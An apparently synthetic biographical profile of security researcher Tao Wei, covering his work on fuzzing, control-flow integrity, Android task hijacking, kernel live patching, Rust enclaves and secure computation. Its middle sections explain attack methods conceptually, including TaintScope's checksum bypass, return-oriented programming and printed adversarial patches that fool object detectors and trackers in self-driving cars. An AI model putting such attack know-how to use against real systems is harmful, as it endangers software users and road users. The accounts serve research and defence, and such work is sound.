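# Tao Wei (韦韬): a career in computer security, from Peking University to Baidu and Ant Group

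## Who is Tao Wei, and what did he do at Peking University?

Tao Wei (韦韬) is a Chinese computer-security researcher. He is a vice president and the chief technology security officer of Ant Group, the financial-technology company behind the Alipay payment service. He also chairs Ant Misuan, an Ant subsidiary that sells technology for computing on encrypted data. Earlier he worked at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and at FireEye, an American security firm. He began as an academic at Peking University, where he and his students looked for flaws in finished programs and designed defences against attacks that exploit them.

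His conference biographies list these posts in order but without years, so the dates below come from other sources. A magazine article he co-wrote (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2014) lists FireEye as his affiliation. HITB GSEC's *Dr. Tao Wei Chief Security Scientist, Baidu*, a speaker page for a 2019 conference, describes him as head of Baidu's X-Lab. Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2024) gave his Ant titles when it announced a talk for 11 December 2024. The dates of his papers come from *Tao Wei 0002*, his entry in dblp, a widely used computer-science bibliography.

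| Post | Dates | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Peking University, researcher and associate professor | 2006 or earlier to about 2013 | Documented for 2010; both ends inferred from his papers |
| University of California, Berkeley, visiting project scientist | About 2012 to 2013 | Inferred from joint papers of May 2013 |
| FireEye, head of mobile-security research | In post by mid-2014 | 2014 documented; start inferred |
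| Baidu, chief security scientist and head of X-Lab | By 2017; in post in 2019 | 2019 documented; 2017 inferred from a Baidu software project |
| Ant Group, vice president and chief technology security officer | From 2019 or later; in post in December 2024 | 2024 documented; start inferred from his Baidu title in 2019 |
| Ant Misuan, chairman | In post in December 2024 | Documented; the company dates only from June 2024 |
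| Peking University, adjunct professor | From his Baidu years; in post in December 2024 | 2024 documented; start inferred |

Wei (韦) is his family name. Chinese sources put it first, as Wei Tao, and English-language papers put it last. He also uses the English given name Lenx, so the 2014 magazine byline reads Lenx Tao Wei. InfoconDB's speaker page from his Baidu years is titled *Dr. Wei (Lenx) Tao*, which makes Tao look like the surname. Other researchers share the English form of his name, including one at Clemson University in South Carolina and another at Ping An Technology in Shenzhen. The number in the dblp heading separates him from them, and the surest way to tell their papers apart is by the employer printed under the name.

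### Flaws in memory

Most of his university research concerned memory corruption, a family of vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do what its owner did not intend. In memory corruption, a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, which can let an attacker take control of the program.

Suppose, for example, that a 32-bit picture viewer opens a file that declares a width of 65,537 pixels and a height of 16,384, at four bytes a pixel. The picture needs 4,295,032,832 bytes, but the program can count only to 4,294,967,295 before starting again from zero, so its multiplication gives 65,536. Programmers call this an integer overflow. The viewer reserves 65,536 bytes and then copies in the first row, which alone is 262,148 bytes long. The excess overwrites whatever the program stored next to the reserved space. If that includes an address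 the program will later jump to, the person who made the picture can choose where the program jumps.

### The group at Peking University

Tao Wei was an associate professor at Peking University before he joined FireEye, according to his speaker page for the Black Hat security conference. Several biographies call him "Dr." but don't give the university or year of the degree.

His closest senior colleague was Wei Zou, a professor at the university's Institute of Computer Science and Technology and a co-author of the earliest paper dblp lists for Tao Wei, a 2006 study of a cryptographic signature scheme. In 2007 they published two papers with Jian Mao and Yu Chen on decompilation, the recovery of readable program structure from machine code. Decompilation helps people test commercial software, since vendors such as Adobe do not release their source code. By June 2010 "Prof. Wei Tao" was guiding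 a software vulnerability analysis group at the university, according to Peking University's *PKU PhD Candidate Awarded at IEEE Symposium on Security & Privacy 2010* (2010). The candidate was Tielei Wang, whose doctoral supervisor was Zou.

The group repeatedly studied integer overflows. Reports of them in the US National Vulnerability Database rose from one in 2000 to 125 in 2007. In 2009 Wang, Wei, Zou and Zhiqiang Lin published IntScope, a tool that searches machine code for these overflows. A year later another doctoral student, Chao Zhang, was first author of IntPatch, which repairs the dangerous ones as a compiler turns source code into a program.

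### TaintScope: testing programs that reject altered files

Fuzzing is the easiest way to find memory flaws. A tester feeds a program large numbers of damaged files and watches for crashes. Many file formats incidentally block this method because they contain a checksum, a short number computed from the rest of the file and stored with it. The program recomputes the number when it opens the file and rejects the file if the two numbers differ. Almost any random change makes them differ, so the program rejects the test file before it reaches the code that contains the flaw.

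A more sophisticated method, symbolic execution, treats the bytes of the file as unknowns and solves for values that make the program follow a chosen path. But the solvers of the time could not handle a whole checksum algorithm such as MD5.

Wang, Wei and colleagues overcame the obstacle with *TaintScope* (2010), a tool that needs neither the source code nor a description of the file format. It first runs the program on a valid file, labelling every byte with its position. Whenever an instruction combines two values, the result inherits the labels of both. The tool uses these labels to produce two lists. The first shows which bytes reached a sensitive operation, such as a request for memory, and the researchers called these "hot bytes". In a 1,024-byte version of the picture file above, they would be the eight bytes that hold the width and height. The second list shows how many bytes each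 branch in the program depends on. A branch that depends on more than 16 bytes might be a checksum test, because a checksum is computed from most of the file.

That second list can be very long, so TaintScope next runs the program on several good files and a dozen or so damaged ones and compares the branches. P1 and P0 are the sets of branches always taken and never taken with good files, and P1′ and P0′ are the same sets for damaged files. The checksum test should be in (P1 ∩ P0′) ∪ (P0 ∩ P1′), the branches that always go one way for good files and always the other way for damaged ones. This cut the candidates from 5,805 to one in Adobe Acrobat and from 830 to one in Google Picasa. The researchers checked the remaining branches by hand in eight programs, which used six checksum schemes between them, and all of the branches were real checksum tests.

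Once the tool has located the branch, it forces the branch to go the same way it would for a valid file. It can then fuzz freely, mainly by setting the hot bytes to very large, very small or negative values. Focusing on these bytes greatly shrinks the search. The images that Wang and colleagues tried ranged from 770 to about 7,500 bytes, and none had more than 43 hot bytes.

The original program would still reject a file that crashes the modified one, so the last step is to repair the file's checksum. TaintScope runs the file through the original program and treats only the checksum field as unknown. Every other byte is fixed, so the checksum computed from them is a constant. The hard equation Checksum(D) = T(C), where D is the data, C the stored field and T any change of format, then becomes c = T(C) for a known c. A solver can solve this even when the algorithm is MD5. In trials on four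 programs, each repair took between about four and a half and ten minutes, so the tool repairs only files that have already caused a crash. If the repaired file still crashes the original program, the tester has found a real flaw.

Wang and colleagues reported 27 previously unknown vulnerabilities and classified 16 of them as integer overflows. The affected programs included Microsoft Paint, Adobe Acrobat, Google Picasa, ImageMagick and Winamp. Microsoft and Adobe issued security bulletins in response, and the outside organizations Secunia and oCERT confirmed most of the flaws.

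By the researchers' own breakdown, finding 12 of the 27 flaws depended on the checksum bypass. Those 12 were in less familiar software, such as the text editor XEmacs, the browser Amaya and the programming toolkit wxWidgets. The flaws in Paint, Acrobat, Picasa and ImageMagick were all found without the bypass, so the careful choice of bytes was at least as important.

The wxWidgets case does show why the bypass was useful. A PNG image with an extreme width makes a memory request fail, and the toolkit's error handling then releases the same block of memory twice, which an attacker can exploit to take control of the program. A checksum covers the width field, so random changes to an image would almost never have reached this bug.

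A 2007 tool called Flayer could already force branches, and BuzzFuzz had aimed its changes at selected bytes, though it needed the source code. TaintScope combined the two techniques, applied them to compiled programs, and added checksum repair. If a format uses a digital signature instead of a checksum, TaintScope can skip the test but cannot forge a signature that the real program would accept. Its tracking also works poorly on fully encrypted files, because every decrypted byte may depend on the whole input.

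### Berkeley, and limits on where a program can jump

Tools like TaintScope find flaws one at a time. In the other half of his academic work, Wei assumed that some flaws would always remain and tried to stop attackers from exploiting them. Much of this work overlapped with his time as a visiting project scientist at Berkeley, a position listed on both his Black Hat page and RSA Conference's *Tao Wei*. According to his InfoconDB biography, he also co-organised BitBlaze, the computer scientist Dawn Song's group, which built tools for analysing machine code. Song co-authored both of Wei's papers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2013.

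Chao Zhang was first author of one of them, *Practical Control Flow Integrity and Randomization for Binary Executables*, with Wei second and Zou last. It addresses attacks in which, as in the picture example, the attacker has overwritten an address. Modern systems stop an attacker from simply running his own code, so he strings together short pieces of code already in the program, which is called return-oriented programming. Control-flow integrity counters this by checking, before the program jumps to an address it has read from memory, that the address is a legitimate destination. The idea was several years old by 2013, but the checks had been slow and hard to add to software already on sale.

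The team's method, CCFIR, works on compiled Windows programs. These programs carry a table of the addresses that Windows must adjust when it loads them at a new place in memory, and CCFIR uses this table to find all the legitimate destinations for jumps and returns. It then adds a new region of memory, the Springboard, which holds a short stub of code leading to each destination, with the stubs in random order. It rewrites the program's computed jumps and returns so that they can land only on a stub of the right type. Because the stubs sit at regular intervals, the program can check an address quickly by testing a few of its bits. Because their order is random, an attacker must also guess which stub leads where.

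On SPECint2000, a standard set of speed tests, the protection slowed programs by 3.6 percent on average and 8.6 percent at worst. Protected versions of Internet Explorer 6 and Firefox 3.6 withstood the real attacks the team tried.

Critics soon pointed out that the stepping stones are shared, so a hijacked return, though restricted, can still go to many places that another return might properly use. Minghua Wang, Yin and colleagues (2015) judged the rules of CCFIR and a similar system "too permissive", since a skilled attacker could still build an attack from the permitted jumps. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Forward-Edge Control-Flow Integrity for COTS Binaries via Arm BTI*, still found that many methods for protecting finished programs guard calls and jumps poorly, because it is hard to work out from machine code alone where a program should go.

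### "Eternal War in Memory"

The second 2013 paper, *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, was a survey led by László Szekeres of Stony Brook University, with Mathias Payer, Wei and Song as co-authors ("SoK" is short for "systematization of knowledge"). Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013) asked why memory corruption was still a serious threat after more than 30 years and a great many proposed defences. They broke an attack into stages, from the first bad pointer to the final takeover, and sorted the defences by the stage at which each one acts. They showed that real attacks could defeat every protection then in wide use. Researchers had proposed stricter protections, but vendors had not adopted them, mainly because they slowed programs down or broke compatibility with existing code. The survey put the tolerable slowdown at roughly 10 percent, and CCFIR stayed below that. In a 2015 summary of *SoK*,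 the software engineer Adrian Colyer concluded that the best solution is to write programs in a language that rules such errors out, and that any other approach is complicated.

### The BlueHat Prize and the "first four papers"

Two claims from these years recur in his biographies, and neither is quite as solid as it sounds.

According to his Black Hat page, Wei led a team that won a "special recognition award" in Microsoft's 2012 BlueHat Prize with "a high-performance software hardening approach". The contest asked for new defences against memory attacks, and Moussouris (2012), who ran Microsoft's work with outside researchers, counted 20 entries. Microsoft (2012) announced three winners: Vasilis Pappas took $200,000, Ivan Fratric $50,000 and Jared DeMott $10,000. The announcement mentions neither a special recognition award nor a Peking University team. Moussouris had promised to publish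 the other contestants' names later, so a lesser award is quite possible. Tsinghua University's *张超副教授*, the staff page of Chao Zhang, who has taught there since 2016, offers some support, as it lists a special nomination award (特别提名奖) in the same contest among Zhang's honours. Both statements come from people who say they received the award, so they are decent evidence but not confirmation from Microsoft. The entry was probably an early form of CCFIR, given the shared team member, the subject and the date.

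The other claim is that Wei "led his team to publish the first four papers from China" at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the most selective conferences in the field. The number matches dblp, which lists four papers there with his name on them between 2010 and 2013: TaintScope, a 2012 paper on removing hidden back doors from login systems, CCFIR, and the survey. Peking University, Wei's employer, reported at the time that TaintScope was the first paper by mainland Chinese researchers in the symposium's 31 years, which supports the claim for the first of the four. The university also reported that the paper won Wang the Best Student Paper award.

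It is harder to confirm that the other three papers came before any from other Chinese groups, because Wei's publication list can't rule out that another group had a paper accepted between 2010 and 2013. The survey is also odd to count as a paper from China, since its first author worked in New York State and Wei was the only one of its four authors with a Peking University background. Without it, his team has three papers, whose first authors were Tielei Wang, Shuaifu Dai and Chao Zhang.

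## What did he do at FireEye and Baidu?

At FireEye, Tao Wei led the mobile-security research team as a senior staff research scientist, according to Black Hat. RSA Conference also gives him the title of senior manager for advanced research. The team looked for flaws in phone software, identified malicious apps and tried to stop apps from leaking private data. His later biographies often skip FireEye. His 2019 page at HITB GSEC, for instance, goes straight from Peking University to Baidu.

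In 2014 he and his colleague Yulong Zhang gave a talk at Black Hat about the advertising code inside popular Android apps. Wei (2018), then at Baidu, discussed it again in *From Memory Safety to Non-bypassable Security*, a talk at DEF CON China. The code communicated over an unencrypted connection. An attacker who intercepted it could learn where a phone was, wait until it reached a place such as a chief executive's office, and then take photographs or record video. Wei used the attack, which corrupted no memory, to argue that memory safety alone is not enough.

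### Task hijacking

The team worked with Pennsylvania State University on a 2015 study of Android multitasking. Android groups the screens a person visits into a "task", a stack that the back button steps down through. Screens from different apps can share one stack, even though Android otherwise keeps apps apart. *Towards Discovering and Understanding Task Hijacking in Android* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed that a malicious app could use this to insert its own screen into another app's stack. Someone who tapped their bank's icon might then see a fake login page, with nothing on the screen to show that it was fake.

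To find such openings, the researchers simulated a phone with three apps, one malicious, and two screens in each. They searched the possible changes to the stacks for any that mixed malicious and harmless screens, then confirmed by hand that those they reported worked on real systems. Fake screens and attacks that locked people out of their apps worked on Android versions 3 to 5.0, even against the system's own apps. A third attack, which spied on the user, worked only on 5.0. The malicious app had to be on the phone already, but it needed only common permissions such as internet access.

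Ren and colleagues also examined 6.8 million apps from various Android markets. They found that many legitimate apps relied on the same multitasking features, so Google could not simply switch those features off.

eTeknix's *New Android Vulnerability Affects Everything on the Device* (2015) reported that Google's press office thanked the researchers for their "theoretical research" and said that its existing app checks protected users. But according to *Android task hijacking*, a guide from the mobile-security company Guardsquare, one form of the attack, now known as StrandHogg, works on every version before Android 11, which Google released in 2020.

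### The move to Baidu's X-Lab

Wei moved to Baidu between the summers of 2015 and 2016, judging by his listed affiliations. The task-hijacking paper, from August 2015, lists him at FireEye. The August 2016 slides for *Adaptive Kernel Live Patching* (Zhang and Wei, 2016), another Black Hat talk, list him at Baidu X-Lab. He was Baidu's chief security scientist by May 2018, when he spoke at DEF CON China. He gave X-Lab as his affiliation on papers for conferences in November 2019 and March 2020, though researchers usually finish such papers months earlier.

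X-Lab was the research laboratory of Baidu's security business. Baidu publicised the lab's early work in a press release, *Baidu Blue-Lotus Finishes 2nd at DEFCON, Shows China's Strength in Network Security* (PR Newswire, 2016). According to the release, Zhang and Wei had found a flaw that let an intruder take full control of any Pebble smartwatch, and the manufacturer had added them to its hall of fame.

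Several of the X-Lab staff had worked with Wei before. Zhang came from FireEye and continued to work on mobile threats. Yu Ding, a co-author from Wei's Peking University years, specialised in protected areas of Intel processors. Mingshen Sun, who had written a 2016 paper with Wei on tracking data inside Android, also worked on protected computing. Chenfu Bao led a team on the security of phones, connected devices and the Linux kernel, according to InfoconDB. Yueqiang Cheng studied weaknesses in the protected areas of Intel processors. Zhenyu Zhong and Yunhan Jia worked on the security of AI.

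### Patching Android phones without their makers

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps apps apart, so an attacker who takes over a phone's kernel can reach everything on the phone, including payment apps. Wei called the problem "the blood cancer of the Android OS" in his 2016 talk.

Researchers were finding plenty of kernel flaws, but patches reached phones slowly or never. Google or the phone maker writes and tests a patch, the mobile carrier tests it again on its own network, and then the owner might not install it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Android Kernel Live Patching*, argued that makers and carriers have little reason to hurry because they would rather sell a new phone. Makers usually stopped updating a model within a year.

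Baidu's app collected kernel versions from 30 million devices with their owners' consent. Judging by the kernels' build dates, 30 percent of the devices were still vulnerable in November 2016 to a flaw that had been public for 14 months, and 47 percent to another that had been public for eight months.

To solve this, the team built KARMA, a system that lets an outside company patch a phone while it is running. KARMA leaves the faulty code alone and puts a filter in front of it. For example, one flaw in a Wi-Fi driver let an attacker send a packet that declared a larger size than it really had. A filter can compare the two sizes, reject the packet and return an ordinary error code, which the rest of the kernel already handles. The patches are short programs in Lua, a simple memory-safe language, and can read the kernel's memory but not write to it.

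The harder problem was that kernels varied so much between phones. Chen and colleagues collected 1,139 kernels from 520 phone models and found that the same source code often produced quite different machine code on different phones. Many makers did not publish their source code. KARMA therefore searches each kernel for the function that contains the flaw. It then tests whether that function behaves like the original, using symbolic execution, the technique TaintScope used to repair checksums. In the team's tests, a comparison took 12.5 seconds on average. A single patch suited 96.3 percent of the vulnerable kernels for one flaw, but for another the largest group of matching kernels made up only 42.8 percent, so engineers might need to write several versions of a patch.

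The team could write adaptable patches for 71 of 76 critical kernel flaws, or 93.4 percent. The other five needed conventional patches to the machine code, which people have to check by hand. In a 2016 press release, Baidu had put the share at 99.4 percent of known flaws. The 93.4 percent figure is more reliable because the researchers listed the flaws they counted, though it measures how many flaws they could patch, not how many phones they protected. The slowdown from patching was under 1 percent.

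KARMA's main practical weakness was that it needs deep access to the phone. Either the maker installs it at the factory or the owner has to "root" the phone, which often means exploiting the kind of flaw that KARMA closes. A patch that skips the makers' and carriers' tests can also make a phone unstable, so the team let users disable a bad one by holding down a key as the phone restarts. In 2017 Baidu was working with several makers to install KARMA on future models. Zhang, Bao and others at X-Lab later continued the work without Wei, producing such patches automatically in *Automatic Hot Patch Generation for Android Kernels* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2020).

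### Rust inside protected enclaves

KARMA defends the operating system, while the Rust SGX SDK, which X-Lab released in 2017, is for programs that must stay secure even if the operating system is compromised.

It builds on the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that hides code and data even from the computer's operating system. Intel's version is called SGX, and its protected areas are called enclaves. A hospital could use an enclave to analyse patient records on a rented server without letting the server's owner read them.

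The hardware protects the enclave from outside access, but not from bugs in the program inside. Most developers wrote enclave programs in C or C++, which allow the same memory corruption inside an enclave as outside it. Attackers could then use return-oriented programming, which Wei's CCFIR was designed to resist, to make an enclave leak its secrets. Shuffling the memory layout is an incomplete defence because parts of SGX's own supporting code always sit at fixed addresses.

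Strict protections often break existing software, as Wei's 2013 survey had noted, but SGX was new and little software had been written for it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Memory Safe Enclave Programming with Rust-SGX*, saw this as a chance to write enclave programs in a safe language from the start. They chose Rust because it is nearly as fast as C. Rust gives each piece of memory one owner and releases it automatically when the owner is finished. Other parts of the program can borrow the memory, but while one part may change it, no other part may use it. The compiler checks these rules before the program runs.

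The team built the kit as a layer of Rust on top of Intel's code, because Intel had already written the basic functions of SGX in C, C++ and assembly language, and rewriting the cryptography would have made it slower. They checked Intel's functions by hand and found that none of them frees memory belonging to the calling program or keeps a reference to it. They then wrote a formal proof that calls between the Rust layer and Intel's code preserve Rust's guarantees. Intel's services ran less than 5 percent slower through the new kit than through Intel's own.

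Huibo Wang and colleagues stated the guarantee's limits. It does not cover flaws in Intel's underlying code or stop an attacker from inferring secrets from side effects such as the timing of memory access. A programmer can also still switch off Rust's checks with the keyword "unsafe". In his 2018 talk, Wei advised keeping unsafe parts small, separate and clearly marked so that developers can replace them quickly.

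The kit has outlasted Wei's time at Baidu. In August 2019 X-Lab offered it to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects, together with MesaTEE, a larger platform for computing on sensitive data. Apache Teaclave's *Aapache Incubation Proposal* (2019) lists Wei among nine initial committers, the people with the right to change the code. The proposers expected to spend two years or less in Apache's trial programme, but it took more than six. The Apache Software Foundation (2026) announced on 7 January 2026 that the project, now called Teaclave, had become a full top-level project. Its chair is Zhaofeng Chen, another of the nine committers and a co-author of CCFIR.

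Development has continued, and Ecosyste.ms' *teaclave-sgx-sdk*, a page that tracks the code, lists changes up to September 2025. According to Apache Teaclave's *teaclave sgx sdk*, the developers have rewritten most of Intel's part in Rust, so version 2.0 needs only a small portion of the original. This removes much of the unsafe code in the first version.

### Attacks through the enclave's interface

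An enclave still has to exchange data with the ordinary program around it, and attackers can abuse that exchange. In 2020 Wei co-wrote a paper on this problem, *COIN Attacks*, with Cheng and two researchers at Florida State University, one of them Khandaker. *COIN Attacks* describes the interface between the enclave and the program as the enclave's main attack surface, because SGX treats everything outside the processor as untrusted. An attacker who controls the operating system can call the enclave's functions in an unexpected order, with unexpected inputs, or several at once.

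An enclave that stores passwords might have one function that checks the owner's identity and another that returns a password. If the second function assumes that the first has already run, an attacker can skip the check by calling the second function directly, and get a password even though the hardware works perfectly.

The researchers built a tool to search for such mistakes and found 52 vulnerabilities in ten open-source SGX projects, according to Florida State University. Rust would prevent some of the memory errors that bad inputs can cause, but it would not make the password program check the owner's identity first.

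### Checks that an attacker cannot go around

Wei had already taken up this kind of problem in his 2018 talk. He proposed that developers use a machine-checked proof to show that every path from a program's input to a sensitive operation passes the necessary security check. For example, no request to an online shop should reach the customer database without passing the login check. The program must be memory-safe first, because corrupted memory can create paths that don't appear in the code. Wei accepted that an automatic checker cannot both catch every bypass and avoid all false alarms, and he chose to catch every bypass.

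A request that passes the login check may still contain harmful data. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form, and a poorly written program runs it. OpenRASP, another X-Lab-era project at Baidu, is meant to stop such attacks while the program is running. According to his InfoconDB biography, Wei "initiates, directs and promotes" both OpenRASP and the Rust SGX SDK.

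The usual defence is a web application firewall, which sits in front of a website and compares incoming requests with known attack patterns. It has no information about what the program will do with a request, so it may block harmless text or miss an attack in an unfamiliar form. OpenRASP runs its checks inside the application server, at the points where the program is about to query a database, open a file or contact another machine. In *Java底层防护*, an analysis of the code, threedr3am (2019) quotes the developers' claim that only successful attacks trigger an alarm. That claim is too strong for any detector that relies on rules, but OpenRASP does have more information than a firewall because it can inspect the finished database command.

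OpenRASP has fared worse than the Rust kit. In February 2026, Suphi Cankurt, who reviews security tools, described it as the most popular open-source product of its kind, with a slowdown of 1 to 4 percent. But he found that it appeared inactive, with no release since January 2022. MesaLock Linux, a version of Linux whose everyday programs X-Lab rewrote in Rust and Go, stopped even earlier, with no change to its main code since November 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms' *mesalock-distro*.

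### Early attacks on machine vision

Wei also argued in the 2018 talk that AI systems need much better security than ordinary software. He pointed out that a browser can stop an attack by crashing, but a crash in a self-driving car's software might kill someone. Later that year he and his colleagues began publishing on a different weakness of such cars, the neural networks that recognise objects in camera images.

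Researchers already knew that small, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misidentify what it showed. Most of these changes were digital, but an attacker on the street can't edit the image inside a car's computer. Zhong, Jia and colleagues (2018) tried printed patches instead in *Perception Deception*, a Black Hat Europe talk that Wei co-authored. They wanted to make YOLOv3, a widely used object-detection model, either detect an object that wasn't there or miss one that was.

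The attacks succeeded only "with careful setup" and with full knowledge of the network's internals. Printers changed the colours, and the patch looked different from each distance and angle. The team designed the patches to tolerate some of this variation, but they dealt with changing light by finding a place where the light was stable. They did not test any commercial car. The talk established that such attacks were possible, but provided much less information about how likely they were on a road.

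A car's software also tracks detected objects from one video frame to the next, which smooths over occasional mistakes. At 30 frames a second, a typical tracker of the time dropped an object only after the detector had missed it for 60 frames in a row. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, calculated that an attack on the detector alone would therefore have to succeed more than 98 percent of the time. The best road test they cited had reached 72 percent. Even at 98 percent, the chance of fooling 60 frames in a row is about 0.98⁶⁰, or 30 percent, if each frame is independent.

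The researchers found that the smoothing was a weakness. If the detector briefly reports an object slightly out of place, the tracker treats the object as moving and keeps predicting that movement after the detector has recovered. A parked car might seem to pull out into the road for up to two seconds, or a car ahead might vanish for a fifth of a second.

They tested this on 20 clips chosen from a random sample of 100 in Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of road videos. Fooling the detector for three frames in a row misled the tracker nearly every time, while earlier attacks succeeded at most 25 percent of the time with the same number of frames. The high success rate assumes that the detector has already been fooled in all three frames. A patch that worked in 72 percent of frames would fool three in a row about 37 percent of the time, again treating the frames as independent. The team also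 altered recorded video, so they did not measure how often a printed patch would work on a moving car. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2020.

*Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021), by other researchers, soon extended the idea to systems that track pedestrians. Wei and Jia contributed to a 2022 study, listed in dblp, that evaluated how well object detectors resist attacks. Besides printed patches, researchers have also used signals such as infrared light, which people cannot see.

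Physical tests have become more systematic too. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) varied the size, position, rotation, brightness and hue of patches aimed at YOLO detectors and measured the effect of each. The patches' success depended heavily on these conditions and was difficult to maintain in the real world.

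## What has he built at Ant Group?

Tao Wei joined Ant Group in 2019 or 2020. HITB GSEC still listed him as Baidu's chief security scientist in 2019, and the Beijing Cyber Security Conference listed him as a vice president of Ant in August 2020. In December 2020, Zhejiang University (2020) described him and Kui Ren, a professor there, as joint directors of a laboratory for data security and privacy. The laboratory belongs to a centre that the university and Ant set up in 2019, but Wei may have become a director later.

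Ant Group (2024) gave his other group-level title, chief technology security officer, in a July press release. In November 2025, China Daily listed both titles and his chairmanship of Ant Misuan. 数据猿 listed all three roles in *专访蚂蚁集团韦韬:企业AI转型的核心战场在数据*, an interview tied to an April 2026 summit in Fuzhou.

Reports from the autumn of 2026 omit Wei's two group-level titles. 钛媒体's *蚂蚁密算韦韬：企业AI进不了生产，卡点不在模型*, from 23 September, calls him only chairman of Ant Misuan. 新浪财经's *韦韬：AI不只是工具 正成为通用智力引擎* (2026), from 1 October, adds a visiting professorship at Peking University. In the same weeks, 财经网's *蚂蚁大安全CTO陈亮：智能体商业规模化落地时，安全需要解决的核心问题是信任* (2026) quoted Chen Liang as chief technology officer of Ant's security business. That title differs from Wei's, so the two men could hold their posts at the same time, and reporters often give only the title that suits their subject. No announcement of a change has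 come to light. The spring interview is the latest evidence for Wei's group-level titles, and it is unclear whether he still holds them.

### Security checks woven into running software

Wei's 2020 talk was about a defence that Ant calls the security parallel aspect (安全平行切面). When a large company finds a flaw that affects many of its programs, the security team usually has to wait while the owners of each program change it, test it and release a new version. Ant's method inserts security checks into a program as it runs, so the security team can update the checks without changing the business code.

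The technique comes from aspect-oriented programming, which dates from the 1990s. A programmer writes the code for a routine task, such as logging, once, and a tool inserts it wherever the program needs it. AntTech's *Security Aspect*, a summary of a post by Ant's engineers, describes the security version as a separate layer with its own rules and updates. The layer guards security-sensitive calls and traces the chain of functions that led to each one.

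A good example is the flaw that became public in December 2021 in Log4j2, a free library that many Java programs use to write their logs. If a program logged text containing a certain kind of instruction, the library would contact whatever server the text named and could run the code that came back.

Suppose an attacker types such an instruction into the search box of an online shop. The shop's code passes the text to Log4j2, which uses Java to request a connection to the attacker's server. Just before the connection opens, a woven-in check traces the request back through the chain of calls to the logging library. A logging library does not need to fetch code from an unknown server, so a rule blocks the connection and alerts the security team. The shop's code then resumes and finishes the search as usual.

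Ant had to deal with the real flaw during a December shopping promotion. According to AntTech's *Native Security Paradigm Framework v1.0 Unveiled at the 2023 Waibao Conference Network*, Ant protected the whole site within hours, and the emergency work took 30 person-days instead of 6,000. AntTech calls this a hundredfold gain, but going from 6,000 to 30 is a two-hundredfold reduction. The 30 is the more reliable figure, because the 6,000 is presumably Ant's estimate of how much work it would have needed without the system.

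OpenRASP, from Wei's Baidu years, also put its checks inside the application, but Ant's version covers more of the system. On a phone, for instance, the operating system keeps apps apart but cannot separate an app from the third-party code its developers built into it. The chain of calls shows which of the two requested the owner's location. AntTech's *Native Security Paradigm and Parallel Security Aspects for Enterprise Digital Transformation* extends the idea to network gateways and to patches for the kernel of a running operating system, similar to what KARMA did for Android. Alipay already uses aspects in the small programs that run on its connected devices.

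A layer that can stop any sensitive call is also risky, because a badly written rule could quickly block legitimate payments across the company. It would be useful to know how often that happens and how much the checks slow programs down. The evidence that security aspects work comes from Ant, and none of the papers that dblp listed for Wei by November 2025 mentions them in its title.

In September 2023 Ant and Zhejiang University made aspects part of a broader design guide, the Native Security Paradigm Framework. One of its two principles requires a company to be able to trace every sensitive operation to the person who asked for it and the authority they had. The other, which Wei had proposed in his 2018 DEF CON China talk, is that attackers must have no way around a security check.

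### Computing with secret-shared data

Much of Wei's other work at Ant is about letting organisations combine their data without showing it to each other. For example, a hospital and an insurer might want to check claims against medical records without the insurer seeing the records.

One solution is secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic methods that needs no special hardware. Suppose one clinic has 40 patients with a disease and another has 25. The first clinic splits its number at random into 93 and −53 and sends one piece to each of two computers. The second splits 25 into 14 and 11 and does the same. The first computer adds its pieces and gets 107, and the second gets −42. An insurer that receives both results can add them to get the total, 65, but neither computer has seen either clinic's figure. The figures stay private as long as the two computers don't share their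 pieces.

Addition is fast because each computer can do it alone, but multiplication requires the computers to exchange messages. LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has about seven billion parameters and needs roughly that many multiplications for each token, which is a word or part of a word.

In *PUMA* (2023), Dong, Lu and colleagues, including Wei, ran this model while keeping both its parameters and the user's prompt secret. GeLU and softmax, two functions inside such models, are especially slow to compute on secret data, so the team designed faster approximations. PUMA was about twice as fast as MPCFormer, the best earlier system, and nearly as accurate as the unprotected models, without the extra training that earlier methods needed.

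Even so, it took around five minutes to generate one token. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours. An ordinary server can generate a token from an unprotected model of this size in under a second, so the protected model is more than 300 times slower. That is consistent with Wei's statement to 数据猿 that traditional methods of this kind cost hundreds or thousands of times as much as ordinary computing.

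Wei also co-authored BumbleBee, a later system published in 2025 at NDSS, a leading security conference. PUMA divides the work among three computers and is secure only if no two of them conspire. BumbleBee needs only two parties, such as the model's owner and its user, so they don't have to find a trustworthy third, but it requires heavier cryptography. Its first version also dates from 2023, according to dblp, so neither paper is a good guide to how fast the best methods are in 2026.

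### Cryptographic computing

For large jobs, Wei prefers what Ant calls cryptographic computing (密态计算). It combines cryptography with system security and trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor), which he had worked on at Baidu. According to his biography at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, he proposed the version that Ant uses.

In the hospital example, the hospital's computer agrees on an encryption key with Ant's key-management system, then encrypts the records and uploads them. The insurer does the same with its claims. Before the chip can use the keys, it must produce a signed report identifying the program it is running, a step called remote attestation. If the report matches the program the hospital approved, the chip decrypts the records inside its protected area, compares them with the claims, and encrypts its output. The result leaves through a gateway, which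 checks that the hospital has authorised its release. The insurer can decrypt it only after this check. 钛媒体 reported that, under this design, neither administrators nor developers can get around the check.

Wei's main argument for the system is that real jobs have many steps. He explained in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Ant Group launches secure computing platform at Shanghai conference* (2024) that older privacy methods protect a single computation but leave gaps when one step feeds another. The hospital might use multiparty computation to find the patients it shares with the insurer, then pass the list to the next program unencrypted. In Ant's system the list stays encrypted between steps, and whoever controls the key controls the data wherever it goes. Wei had already studied such leaks in a 2020 preprint he co-authored on how private data escapes from federated learning, in which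 several organisations train a model together without pooling their raw data.

### What it costs, and whom it asks people to trust

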